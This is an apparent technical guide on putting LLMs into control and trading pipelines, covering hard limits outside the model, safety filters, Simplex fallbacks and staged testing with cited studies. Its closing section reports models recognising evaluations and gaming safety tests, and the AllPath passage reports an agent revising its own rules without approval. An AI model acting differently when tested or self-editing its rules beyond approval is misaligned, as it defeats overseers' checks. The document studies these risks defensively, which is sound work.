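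In another request, the operator asked for a temperature between 38 and 42 degrees and heater power between 20% and 70%. The controller treated the power range as a strict limit but the temperature range as a preference, with a penalty for leaving it, and the temperature briefly went above 42 degrees. The operator had approved both settings, but the system is meant for people who aren't control experts and can't be expected to know which settings are strict. The approval screen should show which ones are, and the software should reject a request for a strict limit that it can't enforce.

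*An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems* (2025) uses LLM agents to choose controllers as well as tune them, for machines that process material in continuous rolls. The agents' prompts require validation before any change goes into use. A team that copies this design should also have the deployment software enforce that requirement.

A specification can be as short as two numbers. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes a simulated distillation column, which separates a mixture of two liquids. Every five minutes, an LLM set two targets, the compositions of the top and bottom products, and a model predictive controller adjusted the column to meet them. When the column had to reach new targets under unusual conditions, the accumulated error was 36% or less of the error with the controller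 alone. But adding the LLM made the error about ten times as large when the column only had to stay steady through disturbances.

The LLM abandoned the required purity in six of the ten runs in one set. A check outside the model limited the error but did not bring the column back to its specification. A one-line change to the prompt then stopped the behavior. A second LLM also handled disturbances badly. Rosenthal recommends leaving everyday regulation to the ordinary controller and using the LLM only when the plant needs a new plan. The same advice probably applies to trading, where an LLM could choose a new schedule after major news and leave the child orders to the execution algorithm.

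### Proposing actions to fixed logic

Process engineers have long used simple selectors to settle conflicts between controllers. A MAX selector passes on the largest proposed value, and a MIN selector the smallest. In *A Systematic Approach to Multi-Agent AI from Advanced Regulatory Control Theory*, Nogueira and Skogestad (2026) kept the selectors and put an LLM agent in charge of each feedback loop. They tested this on the ventilation of a dairy barn.

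Suppose one agent handles temperature and proposes running the fans at 25% to keep the barn warm, while another handles humidity and proposes 40%. A MAX selector chooses 40%, and neither agent can override it. Nogueira and Skogestad's central claim is that fixed rules like this one resolve every conflict between constraints, whatever the LLMs propose.

That guarantee covers only how the system chooses between proposals. If the humidity agent mistakenly proposes 100% on a freezing night, the MAX selector will choose 100%. Adding a MIN selector with a fixed value of 60% would cap the fans at that speed. An engineer can work out this worst case without running the LLMs, but has to remember to include the cap.

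The agents used Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model that ran offline on a consumer graphics card and made a decision every five minutes. The agents also wrote a reason for each decision for the plant's logbook, although these may not be the real reasons. The test covered one barn over four days of mixed-season weather, so it shows that the design can work but not how often it fails. Nogueira and Skogestad also tried an LLM as the coordinator, at a slower pace. A team that let an LLM resolve the conflicts would lose the guarantee, which comes from the fixed rules.

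The roles can also be reversed, so that fixed components make the proposals and the model chooses among them. The options agent described earlier works this way, since it can only decline trades that ordinary code has already approved. In *Large Language Model Guided Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control*, by Demirel, Fernengel and colleagues, four trained controllers each proposed a setting for a simulated heat pump every five minutes, and an LLM either picked one or blended two. A blend always lies between the two proposals. For example, a weight of 0.7 on a proposal of 0.2 and a weight of 0.3 on a proposal of 0.6 gave a setting of 0.32. If the LLM's output was invalid, one of the four controllers took over.

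The best version scored 5.1% higher than the best single controller on a measure that combined comfort and cost. This doesn't show that the LLM was needed, because the prompt gave it the expected immediate reward for each proposal, and one line of code could have picked the highest.

Blending controllers can also be unsafe in other settings. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average steers straight into it. Using one controller at a time avoids that problem, but switching rapidly between two stable controllers can make the system unstable, so separate stability proofs for each controller don't cover the combined system.

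### Deciding directly

The argument for letting the model decide is strongest when nobody could have written the rules in advance. A fixed controller handles only the faults its designers thought of. A PID controller can't use a technician's note that a valve is fitted backwards, and an engineer may not be available at night. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes LLM agents for faults of this kind. It cites a 2023 experiment in which an LLM, with very little tuning for the task, ran a heating and cooling system about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning. The LLM also handled changes in weather and occupancy.

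Direct use also makes sense for work that has always involved judging text, such as deciding which complaints to read first. The old component may have offered few guarantees for this work, and a person can easily correct a mistake.

But a model doesn't need direct control to use text. It could read the technician's note and change a target or propose a new setting for the old controller to carry out. The team gives up nothing this way unless the right response is something the old controller can't do.

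*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology) compares two ways of using an LLM directly. In one, the LLM replaced the analysis and planning steps of an existing feedback loop, while ordinary code still collected the data and carried out the plan. In the other, the LLM was an agent that decided which data to fetch and when to act. In both, code discarded any action that broke the system's rules. The tasks were to save energy in a wireless sensor network without losing too much data, and to contain malware by cutting connections without breaking up the network.

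The agents did well on some measures. With the model Qwen, the agent lost 6.5% of the sensor network's data packets, compared with 11.4% under expert-written rules, but used about 12% more energy. In the malware task, it kept about 90% of machines healthy, compared with 81% under the expert's rules, but left fewer connections working.

Many of the proposed actions broke the rules:

| Decision-maker | Invalid proposals, sensor network | Invalid proposals, malware |
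|---|---|---|
| Expert's rules | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 39.5% | 70.5% |
| Qwen in the existing loop | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen as an agent | 10.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral in the existing loop | 42.4% | 61.8% |
| Ministral as an agent | 34.5% | 86.3% |

In the malware task, the agents mostly tried to cut links that would have left a machine with too few connections. They made only about one proposal per step, so the number of rejected actions was smaller than a reader might expect from the percentages. Still, the good results came from the LLM and the rule-checking code together, so a team that copied only the LLM could get much worse results.

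The expert's rules took about 2 milliseconds per decision. The LLMs typically took 1 to 9 seconds in the existing loop and 11 to 45 seconds as agents. Both LLM setups were fast enough for these tasks, but many physical processes need faster decisions.

Kara and colleagues conclude that LLMs are not a "drop-in replacement" for well-made rules, but are attractive where no expert is available to write them. The models tested had 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones might well break fewer rules. Kara and colleagues also suggest having the LLM write the rules and an ordinary loop carry them out, which would move the model offline.

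US and Australian cybersecurity agencies and their international partners advise that LLMs should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, the computers that run factories, power grids and other physical systems where people could get hurt. They published this advice in December 2025 in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

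That allows an LLM to reduce a heater's energy use while an independent shut-off protects the building. But it can be hard to tell which decisions concern safety. The range of 38 to 42 degrees in Pershing and colleagues' experiment looked like a tuning request. If a chemical had become dangerous at 42 degrees, the LLM's choice between a strict limit and a preference would have been a safety decision.

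### Which position to try first

A team should usually start with the position that gives the model the least influence over live decisions, and move to another only if the first is inadequate. For a temperature controller or a TWAP algorithm, a general model can write or tune the code offline, because the inputs are numbers and simulators are available. This approach is harder for a feed ranker, because a short rule is unlikely to match a neural network with hundreds of inputs. But an LLM can translate a member's request into filters or weights and leave the scoring to the existing ranker.

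Some pipelines will use general models in more than one position. For example, one LLM might write the rule that ranks machines while another sets the targets the rule has to meet. The team then has to check each property for every component that can change the final action. The table assumes that people review any code before it runs, and that the solver, selectors and parser work as intended.

| | Writes the optimizer offline | Writes the specification | Proposes to fixed logic | Decides directly |
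|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded action space | Kept, if the interface stays the same | Kept, within the solver's or controller's limits | Kept, if the fixed logic includes limits | Only what the parser and account enforce |
| Interpretability | Code is readable, but its terms may lack a reason | People can read the specification | People can trace the choice, but not the proposals | Mostly lost; written reasons may be false |
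| Verifiability | Possible for properties with a formula | Proof holds only for the specification as written | Covers the fixed logic only | Mostly lost, except for limits outside the model |
| Predictable failure modes | Mostly kept, since people can study the code first | Kept for the solver, but not for misreadings | Kept for conflicts, but not for bad proposals | Mostly lost |
| Main gain | Better or cheaper rules, with no model delay in use | Requests in ordinary language | Flexible proposals with a fixed way to choose | Can respond to situations nobody planned for |
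| Main new weakness | Errors in the evaluator, or changed conditions | A correct solution to the wrong problem | A bad proposal can win | Invalid actions, delays and prompt injection |

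## Setting limits outside the model

When a general model can affect live decisions, hard limits in the code or hardware around it have to provide the guarantees that the model doesn't. Prompt instructions are much weaker. For example, telling the agents in the live trading fleets to state how close they were to liquidation didn't make them take smaller positions.

A team can set hard limits by writing a check on the new component's output for each guarantee in the inventory. The team puts each check where the model can't change it and decides what happens when an output fails.

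### Turning guarantees into checks

| Guarantee of the old component | Check on the new component | If the output fails |
|---|---|---|
| The ranker returns one score per supplied post | The returned list contains every supplied post exactly once | Show the old ranker's order |
| Sales add up to the parent order | Completed sales, open orders and the new order together don't exceed the parent order | Reject the order and alert a trader |
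| The heater's power stays in its range | The output is a number in that range | Use the nearest permitted value, or the old controller's value if there is no number |
| An answer arrives on time | A timer | Use the old component's answer |

Limits set outside the model can't replace some of the guarantees a narrow optimizer provided. A check applied to one output at a time can't confirm that the same input always gives the same output. It also can't keep instructions out of the input, although it can limit their effects.

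The check should run in a separate program, with settings and credentials that the model can't reach, and every route to the market or the equipment should pass through it. Wang and Saxena found broker interfaces that didn't meet these requirements. In one, no code called the limits, and in another, the agent could complete the confirmation step by itself.

If an agent can edit its own rules, the edits need limits too. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that trades a simulated account at live prices and proposes changes to its own strategies every night. Ordinary code lets these proposals change a strategy's reasoning and trading rules, but not who must approve its orders or whether the system monitors it, so the agent can't give itself permission to trade without approval.

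An LLM can help write the checks, for instance by turning a written policy such as "no more than 10% in one stock" into code. Xia and colleagues warn that this brings randomness into a layer that people expect to be deterministic. A team can avoid the problem by generating the code once, reviewing it and freezing it.

How a pipeline should respond to a failed check depends on what happens if it does nothing. If code drops a bad order to buy shares, the account usually stays as it was. If a pump has failed in a chemical plant, dropping the model's proposal may leave the plant running until it shuts down.

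### Keeping recommendations inside the catalogue

A recommender that writes titles needs a limit that the old ranker had by design. Constrained decoding is one way to provide it, by restricting which tokens the software may choose at each step.

Suppose a catalogue holds three films, *The Lion King*, *The Lion in Winter* and *The Matrix*, and each word is one token. Software stores the titles in a prefix tree, where titles that begin with the same tokens share a path until they differ. After "The Lion", the tree allows only "King" and "in". If the model gives "Sleeps" a probability of 0.60, "King" 0.30 and "in" 0.10, the software sets "Sleeps" to zero and rescales the others to 0.75 and 0.25. The invented film *The Lion Sleeps* can't appear, but the member may get a film mainly because its title starts with the same two words.

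A team can instead let the model write freely and match its text to the catalogue afterwards, an approach *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) also describes. This works with hosted models whose token probabilities the team can't alter. But someone has to decide what counts as a match. An exact comparison rejects "Rocky 2" if the catalogue has "Rocky II", and a loose one may accept a different product with a similar name.

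Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, found that the measured share of invented items in identical outputs changed by a factor of about ten depending on the rule used to match items to the catalogue. With a rule checked against human judgments, four LLMs without special training went outside the catalogue in 0.6% to 2.7% of film recommendations and 49% to 61% of toy recommendations. Discarding items in which the models expressed low confidence didn't help, changing these rates by at most 1.65 percentage points.

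*Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best before-and-after comparison of constrained decoding. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 (8B) to recommend ten items to each of 10,000 users, then added a prefix tree and changed nothing else. The hit rate is the share of users whose next real choice was among the ten.

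| | Steam games | Films and TV | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the catalogue, no constraint | 1.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
| Outside the catalogue, with constraint | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hit rate, no constraint | 7.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Hit rate, with constraint | 7.5% | 14.0% | 5.8% |

The constraint did not reduce accuracy, and it improved accuracy most for toys, where the unconstrained model had filled many of its ten places with invented or repeated items. With further training and shorter titles, the hit rates rose to 8.7%, 14.7% and 6.6%. SASRec, a conventional recommender, scored 6.9%, 15.1% and 5.9%, so the LLM was better on the first and third datasets and slightly worse on the second.

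The fully trained model's score on a programming test fell from 64% to between 58% and 60%, which matters if the model is also used for other tasks. The drop came from the fine-tuning, not the prefix tree. Generating titles token by token also remains too slow for many large services.

The zeros in the table depend on the model outputting a marker that opens each item, because the software applies the tree only after that marker. When Liao and colleagues prompted an untuned Llama 3 to use the marker, between 2.6% and 11.9% of its recommendations were still outside the catalogue. In a test with conversations, it produced the right number of markers in only 40% to 72% of its recommendation turns, while the fine-tuned version always did. If a pipeline needs only a list, its code can open each item itself, so that the limit no longer depends on what the model learned.

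A prefix tree also doesn't control the length of the list or stop an item from appearing twice. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), which uses the same kind of decoder, measures both separately for this reason. Ordinary code can remove each title from the tree once the model has chosen it, and end the list after ten titles.

Some researchers consider the constraint unnecessary. *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders* (2025) reports that recommenders trained to output short item codes learn to produce mostly valid ones without it. That may be true of codes, but it isn't true of models that write titles, as the 35.9% for toys shows. Even with codes, looking each one up in the catalogue takes little compute and ensures that only valid ones are used.

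### Limits on trades

A trading limit can apply to a single order, to the whole position or to the possible loss. A cap of 1,000 shares per order would stop a mistyped order for a million, but it would not have stopped Knight's runaway orders, which were individually normal. A position limit applies to the total of the new order, existing holdings and orders that haven't traded yet. Those figures should come from the broker's records, because a model's own record of its holdings may be wrong.

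Neither limit measures how much an options position can lose. If all the options are on one share and expire on the same day, code can calculate the maximum loss exactly. The profit or loss at expiry, plotted against the share price, is a series of connected straight lines that bend only at the strikes. The worst result is therefore at a price of zero or at one of the strikes, unless the last line slopes downwards, which makes the loss unlimited. For the bull put spread discussed earlier, the results at $0, $95 and $100 are −$400, −$400 and +$100, and the last line is flat, so the maximum loss is $400. Without the protective put, the maximum loss is $9,900, so a $500 limit would allow the full spread but block the sold put on its own.

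Limits can also trap a trader in a bad position, so AllPath's caps on order value never block an order that closes an option position. This is safe in AllPath because the agent can only buy options and sell those it has already bought. In an account that holds a spread, however, selling the protective put also closes a position, and it raises the maximum loss from $400 to $9,900. The exemption should cover orders that reduce the maximum loss, whether or not they are labeled as closing orders.

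*Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a fuller set of limits for agents that bet on events. Code outside the prompt caps each trade, the total exposure and the exposure to any one event. It also rejects orders based on out-of-date data. A stop loss closes a position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost, and a further rule blocks new positions when the drawdown is too large:

drawdown = (highest past value − current value) / highest past value

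An account that peaked at $10,000 and now holds $8,900 has a drawdown of 11%, so a 10% limit would block new positions. The caps apply before a trade, whereas the stop loss and the drawdown rule act only after a loss, and a sudden jump in price can push the loss beyond their limits before they take effect.

US law requires brokers to have some of these limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), and it applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. According to a summary of the rule on JD Supra, the controls must be automatic and act before the trade.

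The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit. The broker must also reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. Only approved people and accounts may have access, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades. The broker must keep the controls under its "direct and exclusive control", although it may contract out some of the regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker. It must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

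The rule sets no numeric thresholds. Each broker chooses its own, which must be "reasonably designed" to limit the broker's exposure. A threshold that protects a broker may be far above what a customer can afford to lose, so a firm that connects an agent to a broker still needs its own limits.

### What the gates did in TradeGauntlet

Pre-trade limits can also block good orders. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in a simulated market with two recent models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In each session, the model made one decision per minute for 12 simulated minutes. Its task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, who offers to buy and sell at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices.

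The researchers compared sessions with and without checks, which they call gates. A basic gate rejected any order that was larger than twice the quantity normally available at the best price, would put the account's offers at a third price level on one side, or would trade with the account's own waiting orders. A stricter gate also capped the total of all waiting orders on each side. Separate software raised alerts about suspicious patterns in the orders.

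Neither model caused an alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert was a self-match, where the account traded with itself, which can mislead other traders about real demand. Haiku caused three in 240 sessions without a gate. The table shows Sonnet's results, where volume is the number of lots it both bought and sold.

| Prompt | Strict gate | Sessions with a self-match | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
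| Task only | Off | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Task only | On | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Task and a reminder about conduct | Off | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Task and a reminder about conduct | On | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |

The gate prevented every self-match and reduced Sonnet's volume by about 15%. Most of that reduction probably came from the limit on price levels, which is unrelated to self-matches. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 broke that limit, 16 would have been self-matches, 9 exceeded the cap on the total, and one had another cause. Sonnet often quoted at several prices, which is often legitimate. The limit is meant to stop a form of manipulation that neither model attempted, so it may still be worth having, but a team should know which of its rules reduce volume most. It can find out by logging the reason for each rejection.

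The one-sentence reminder helped Sonnet without clearly reducing its volume. The same sentence reduced Haiku's volume by 2.8 lots, about a fifth, with no detectable benefit. A prompt instruction that works well with one model can therefore have only a downside with another.

The gate rejects exactly the orders that would trigger the self-match alert, so the zeros in the table don't show how Sonnet itself behaved. To judge the model, a team has to look at the orders it attempted.

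### A safety filter for the heater

In control systems, a safety filter checks each proposed action against an equation for the process and changes it if necessary. The room in the stability proof followed x(next) = 0.9x + 0.1u, where x is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm and u is the heater's power above or below its usual level. Suppose an LLM now chooses u, and the room must never be more than 6 degrees too warm. The filter needs

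0.9x + 0.1u ≤ 6, which means u ≤ 60 − 9x

At x = 5.5, the largest safe u is 60 − 49.5 = 10.5. If the LLM proposes 20, applying it would bring the room to 4.95 + 2 = 6.95 degrees, so the filter cuts the proposal to 10.5 and the room reaches exactly 6.

If sunshine or an open door can add up to 0.3 degrees per step, the filter has to leave room for it:

0.9x + 0.1u + 0.3 ≤ 6, which means u ≤ 57 − 9x

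The largest safe u is now 7.5.

A filter also needs at least one action that always passes, and the old controller, u = −4x, provides it. Its output is within the limit if −4x ≤ 57 − 9x, which is true whenever x is 11.4 or less, and the filter never lets x go above 6. At x = 6, for instance, the old controller outputs −24 and the limit is 3. If the heater can go no lower than −10, then −10 also passes.

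Together these steps prove that a room that starts no more than 6 degrees too warm will stay within that limit, whatever the LLM proposes. The proof doesn't depend on the LLM's size, prompt or version. Like the old proof, it assumes that the numbers describing the room are right and the sensor is accurate.

The room is an easy case because its deviation shrinks by itself. A chemical reaction that generates its own heat is harder. Suppose it follows x(next) = 1.1x + 0.1u, with a ceiling of 12 on x and a u that can't go below −10. A filter that looks only one step ahead will let x rise to 11, which is under the ceiling. But even at u = −10, the next values are 11.1 and 11.21, and the eighth is above 12. By then no allowed u could have kept x under the ceiling. The filter has to hold x at or below 10, the highest value from which the available cooling can stop the rise.

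### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture uses the same idea but replaces the whole action instead of trimming it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an unverified high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally used the architecture to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. In the room example, the monitor would reject the proposed action of 20 and switch to the old controller, which would output −22 and reduce the deviation to 2.75 degrees, or at most 3.05 with the disturbance.

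*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex where engineers can't fully verify a learned system, which is the case in nearly every pipeline with a general model in the control loop. *ADMITBench* (2026) mentions a variant, Black-Box Simplex, for controllers whose internals are unavailable, as is usual with a hosted LLM.

Both designs have drawbacks. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that filters can cause chattering, where the action flips rapidly back and forth near a limit. A Simplex monitor can leave the unverified controller running only in states where engineers have proved that the safe controller can recover. If they can prove this only for a small region, the safe controller will take over when it doesn't need to.

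### Checking actions against the plant

A chemical plant has hundreds of valves, pumps and sensors, too many for one inequality to cover. *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control* (Schall, 2026) instead uses the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every device and how the pipes connect them. The LLM can only observe the plant and suggest actions. Ordinary code looks up each suggestion in a map made from the diagrams. It checks that the device exists, that the system can operate it, and that the action agrees with the state the device is designed to take in a failure. It also checks what the action would affect downstream and has a list of forbidden actions for each situation.

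In 50 runs across five simulated processes, the share of runs with an unsafe suggestion ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on the process. The code caught every unsafe suggestion that was structurally invalid or on the forbidden list. It also caught every fault of these kinds in 43 proposals that Schall wrote to test it. This is strong evidence that such checks work as intended, but it can't show how many harmful actions fall outside the two categories.

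*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) came closer to answering that question by simulating the effects of the agents' actions. It tested LLM agents on a simulated acetone plant in 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults, such as a failed pump or a leak. The agents could change targets and start spare pumps, but couldn't override the plant's independent shutdown system. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The table shows how many stops remained with five ways of checking an agent's actions. In the first column of results, the agent could act again every five minutes, while in the others it acted only when something new went wrong.

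| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated actions | GPT-5 nano | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The command is valid | 9 | 7 | 13 |
| The same LLM reviews the action | 11 | 6 | 15 |
| A simulation predicts the next 30 minutes | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules on evidence, authority and procedure | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Fixed rules and a simulation | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Each combination ran only once, so differences of one or two stops may be chance. The fixed rules did well in all three columns, but with another model, Qwen3 8B, they led to eight stops, compared with seven for the bare validity check. They also came with a different planning step, which may explain part of the benefit. Review by the same LLM made the results worse in two of the three columns, and it isn't a hard limit because a model decides whether the action passes.

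These methods would face harder conditions in the real plants they are meant for. In the tests, the simulation used for checking was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the plant's clock stopped while the agents worked out each decision, which took more than six minutes in some set-ups.

The study also shows why the response to a rejection needs thought. When the fixed rules rejected four proposals in a row, the system sent no new command, and this inaction led to 18 stops. In four scenarios where the plant lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. The right response in those cases is to call an operator or begin a controlled shutdown, and the team has to build that response in advance.

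### What limits miss

A limit on each action can miss the harm that several actions do together. The basic gate in TradeGauntlet rejects one order for 60 lots but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price. The stricter gate caps the combined quantity at 20 lots when the normal quantity is 10, so it stops the third of those orders.

Caps on totals can limit manipulation, but a tight cap can also block legitimate trading. Nandi and colleagues had a program search for ways to move the simulated price by displaying orders and then cancelling them. Under one assumption about how prices respond, the cap of 20 lots reduced the benefit of this tactic by 37%, and a cap of 10 by 66%. But when the price response was fitted to real data, the cap of 10 also shut two legitimate market-making programs almost completely out of the market.

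Sequences of commands matter in plants too. In one OperAItor scenario, the agent kept reducing the plant's throughput and changing the reactor's pressure target. Each command was valid, but together they drained a drum elsewhere and stopped the plant after the original fault had gone. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly points out that filters in vehicles usually check for nearby dangers such as collisions, not whether a manoeuvre leaves the car able to finish its trip.

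A check on actions also can't detect a missing action. In AllPath, the agent revised its strategies 56 times over five weeks without human approval, and the code rejected none of the revisions. The owner later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added. The most serious fault was that all four live strategies spent days marked as drafts, so their stop losses were never active. This broke no limit, and the owner found the fault by hand. The system now labels such strategies "not monitored" on every screen. A timer that raises an alarm when an expected event doesn't happen would serve the same purpose in other pipelines.

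A model can make many poor choices without breaking the limits. If the LLM in the heater example proposes 20 at every step, the filter that allows for disturbances will keep the room 5.7 degrees too warm indefinitely on a calm day, without ever exceeding the ceiling. An agent can choose just as badly within its permitted leverage. A tighter limit reduces this harm but also leaves the model less freedom to do its job well.

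For some properties, nobody can write an exact check. Moving the rule "never favour posts that start quarrels" from the prompt to a filter does not turn it into a formula. A team can cap the number of posts that a classifier labels as quarrelsome, but how well the cap works depends on how accurate the labels are.

A correct check can still fail if its data is wrong. Suppose the room is 5.5 degrees too warm but the sensor reads 3.5. The filter calculates a limit of 57 − 31.5 = 25.5 and accepts the proposal of 20, and the room goes to 6.95 degrees or higher. If engineers know that the sensor is never off by more than half a degree, they can add that margin to every reading. At a reading of 5.5, this lowers the largest safe u from 7.5 to 3. They can't do this for a fault of unknown size, so the filter should have its own sensor. A large disagreement between the two sensors should trigger the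 fallback.

The fallback can also hide problems. If the filter changes most of the model's proposals, the filter is effectively controlling the heater, and good results are weak evidence that the model works well. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) discusses designs that reduce unnecessary handovers, but a team first has to know how often they happen. It should record how often each limit acts and investigate when the figure changes, even if nothing has gone wrong. The fallback also needs maintenance. LinkedIn updated its earlier ranker daily, and a ranker like that will be a poor substitute if retraining stops when the general model takes over.

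## Testing the replacement and deciding whether to accept it

Limits outside the model restrict the damage from a bad proposal, but a team also needs to know how often the model makes bad proposals and whether it does the everyday job as well as the old component. The team can test both in four stages, giving the model more influence at each.

| Stage | What the team can learn | What should stop the rollout |
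|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded cases | How often outputs are invalid, and how much they vary | A harmful output that no outside check would catch |
| Running beside the old component without acting | How the model copes with live data, and how long it takes | More late or missing answers than the team agreed to tolerate |
| Limited live use | What the model's own actions lead to | A broken hard limit, or clearly worse results than the old component's |
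| Full use with a way back | Rare failures and gradual changes | An alarm nobody can explain, or a failed return to the old component |

The team should set exact stopping points before each stage starts. Barton and colleagues, who ran the two fleets of trading agents, recalculated one result's p-value as data came in. A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if no real effect exists, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. This one went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277, so anyone free to choose when to stop could have reported the result as significant or not significant.

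### Replaying recorded cases

In a replay, the team gives the model past inputs and records its answers without carrying them out. Before launching DX Terminal Pro, the earlier fleet, Barton and colleagues revised the agents' prompt 24 times in about three weeks. They compared versions on 3,000 saved snapshots, each fixing the market, holdings, instructions and slider settings for one decision. They ran each version 60 times at every slider level. The changes were usually small, such as moving a sentence or removing a number, so they could trace a fault like the reversed trading activity slider to particular wording. They also ran about 2,000 test agents over many turns, which can expose faults that take time to develop, such as invented rules.

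The laboratory tested each fix on the same cases that had exposed the fault. After 24 revisions, a prompt may suit those cases better than new ones. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in FinMem, a published system whose designers chose its risk setting by the return it earned during the test. A team should set some recorded cases aside at the start and use them only once, for the final decision.

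In June 2026, the laboratory replayed 416 cases from the later fleet with three frontier models and scored each decision by its shortfall from the best achievable result. The models scored between 263.27 and 264.37 basis points, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. In a separate test, models had to make a trade in each of 280 situations, which they faced three times. A plain TWAP algorithm would have placed the same order each time, but Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, and two Qwen models changed theirs in about 90% to 95%.

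Barton and colleagues point out that a changed choice is not necessarily worse, because several trades can fit a loosely worded strategy. The varying choices performed about equally well, but no better than random picks. Equal performance on a task where no model shows skill is weak evidence about tasks where skill matters. The difference in stability is more useful, because it affects whether an engineer can reproduce a reported problem.

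A replay can't show the effects of the model's own actions. If an LLM had turned the heater up at 10:00, the room would have been warmer at 10:05, but the replay supplies the temperature that the old controller produced. Similarly, records from a feed ranker contain no reactions to posts that the old ranker never showed. In trading, a replay may also leave out costs. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of one LLM trading system whose Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 0.43 to 0.22 when costs were included.

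An LLM may also have learned from its training data how the recorded events turned out. Giving it only news from before a crash doesn't help if that data included the crash. Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies of LLM trading, chosen to cover a range of designs. The problem was relevant to 16 of them, and 11 of those reported nothing about it. Asking the model what happened is a weak check, because an event may influence its decisions even if it fails to recall the event when asked. It is safer to replay cases from after the model's training ended, and to recheck the dates for each new version. The risk is much lower with a building's private temperature records than with share prices.

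### How much a clean record can show

Suppose a model makes n decisions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the decisions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The team can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Decisions needed without a failure | Time at one decision every five minutes |
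|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 104 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 28 years |

A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the team would need about 47,000 decisions instead of 30,000 to support the rate in the middle row.

Replaying recorded cases is faster than waiting for new ones. At the prices the laboratory paid for its 416 cases, replaying 3 million would cost about $60,000 with Qwen3.7-plus and $1.5 million with Claude Fable 5. But a building that makes one decision every five minutes would need 28 years to record 3 million different cases. Running the same cases repeatedly tests how much the model's answers vary, not how it handles new situations. A thousand buildings could record enough cases in about ten days, but if they were all in the same region, the data would cover only one season.

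Real decisions are rarely independent. In those buildings, if the weather and the maintenance notes hardly change during a day, all 288 of that day's decisions may succeed or fail together. If they always do, 104 days provide 104 trials instead of 30,000, and the team can conclude only that fewer than about 3% of days will go wrong.

Most data fall somewhere between these extremes. In the later trading fleet, treating positions as independent made the uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. Their width shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so each position gave only about a sixth as much information as an independent one (2.5² = 6.25). Adding accounts may not help much either, because different accounts can respond to the same event, as nearly half the agents in DX Terminal Pro did when they bought the same currency within an hour.

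Model updates weaken the evidence further, because a clean record applies only to the version that produced it. If a provider replaces its model every 90 days, a team can observe at most 25,920 decisions from each version. Even with no failures, that record would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 8,600. That may be enough for a heater with a filter and an independent shut-off. A team that needs a much lower rate has to rely on limits outside the model.

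### When a model recognises the test

The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in use. A narrow component can recognise a test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with engine software that detected emissions tests. An LLM may recognise a test from the input without being programmed to.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models are becoming harder to oversee. In 96% of runs of one alignment test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese account of AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Alignment tests look for behaviour the developers don't want, and a routine prompt containing temperatures offers fewer clues that it is a test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models,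 Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching US models within a few months.

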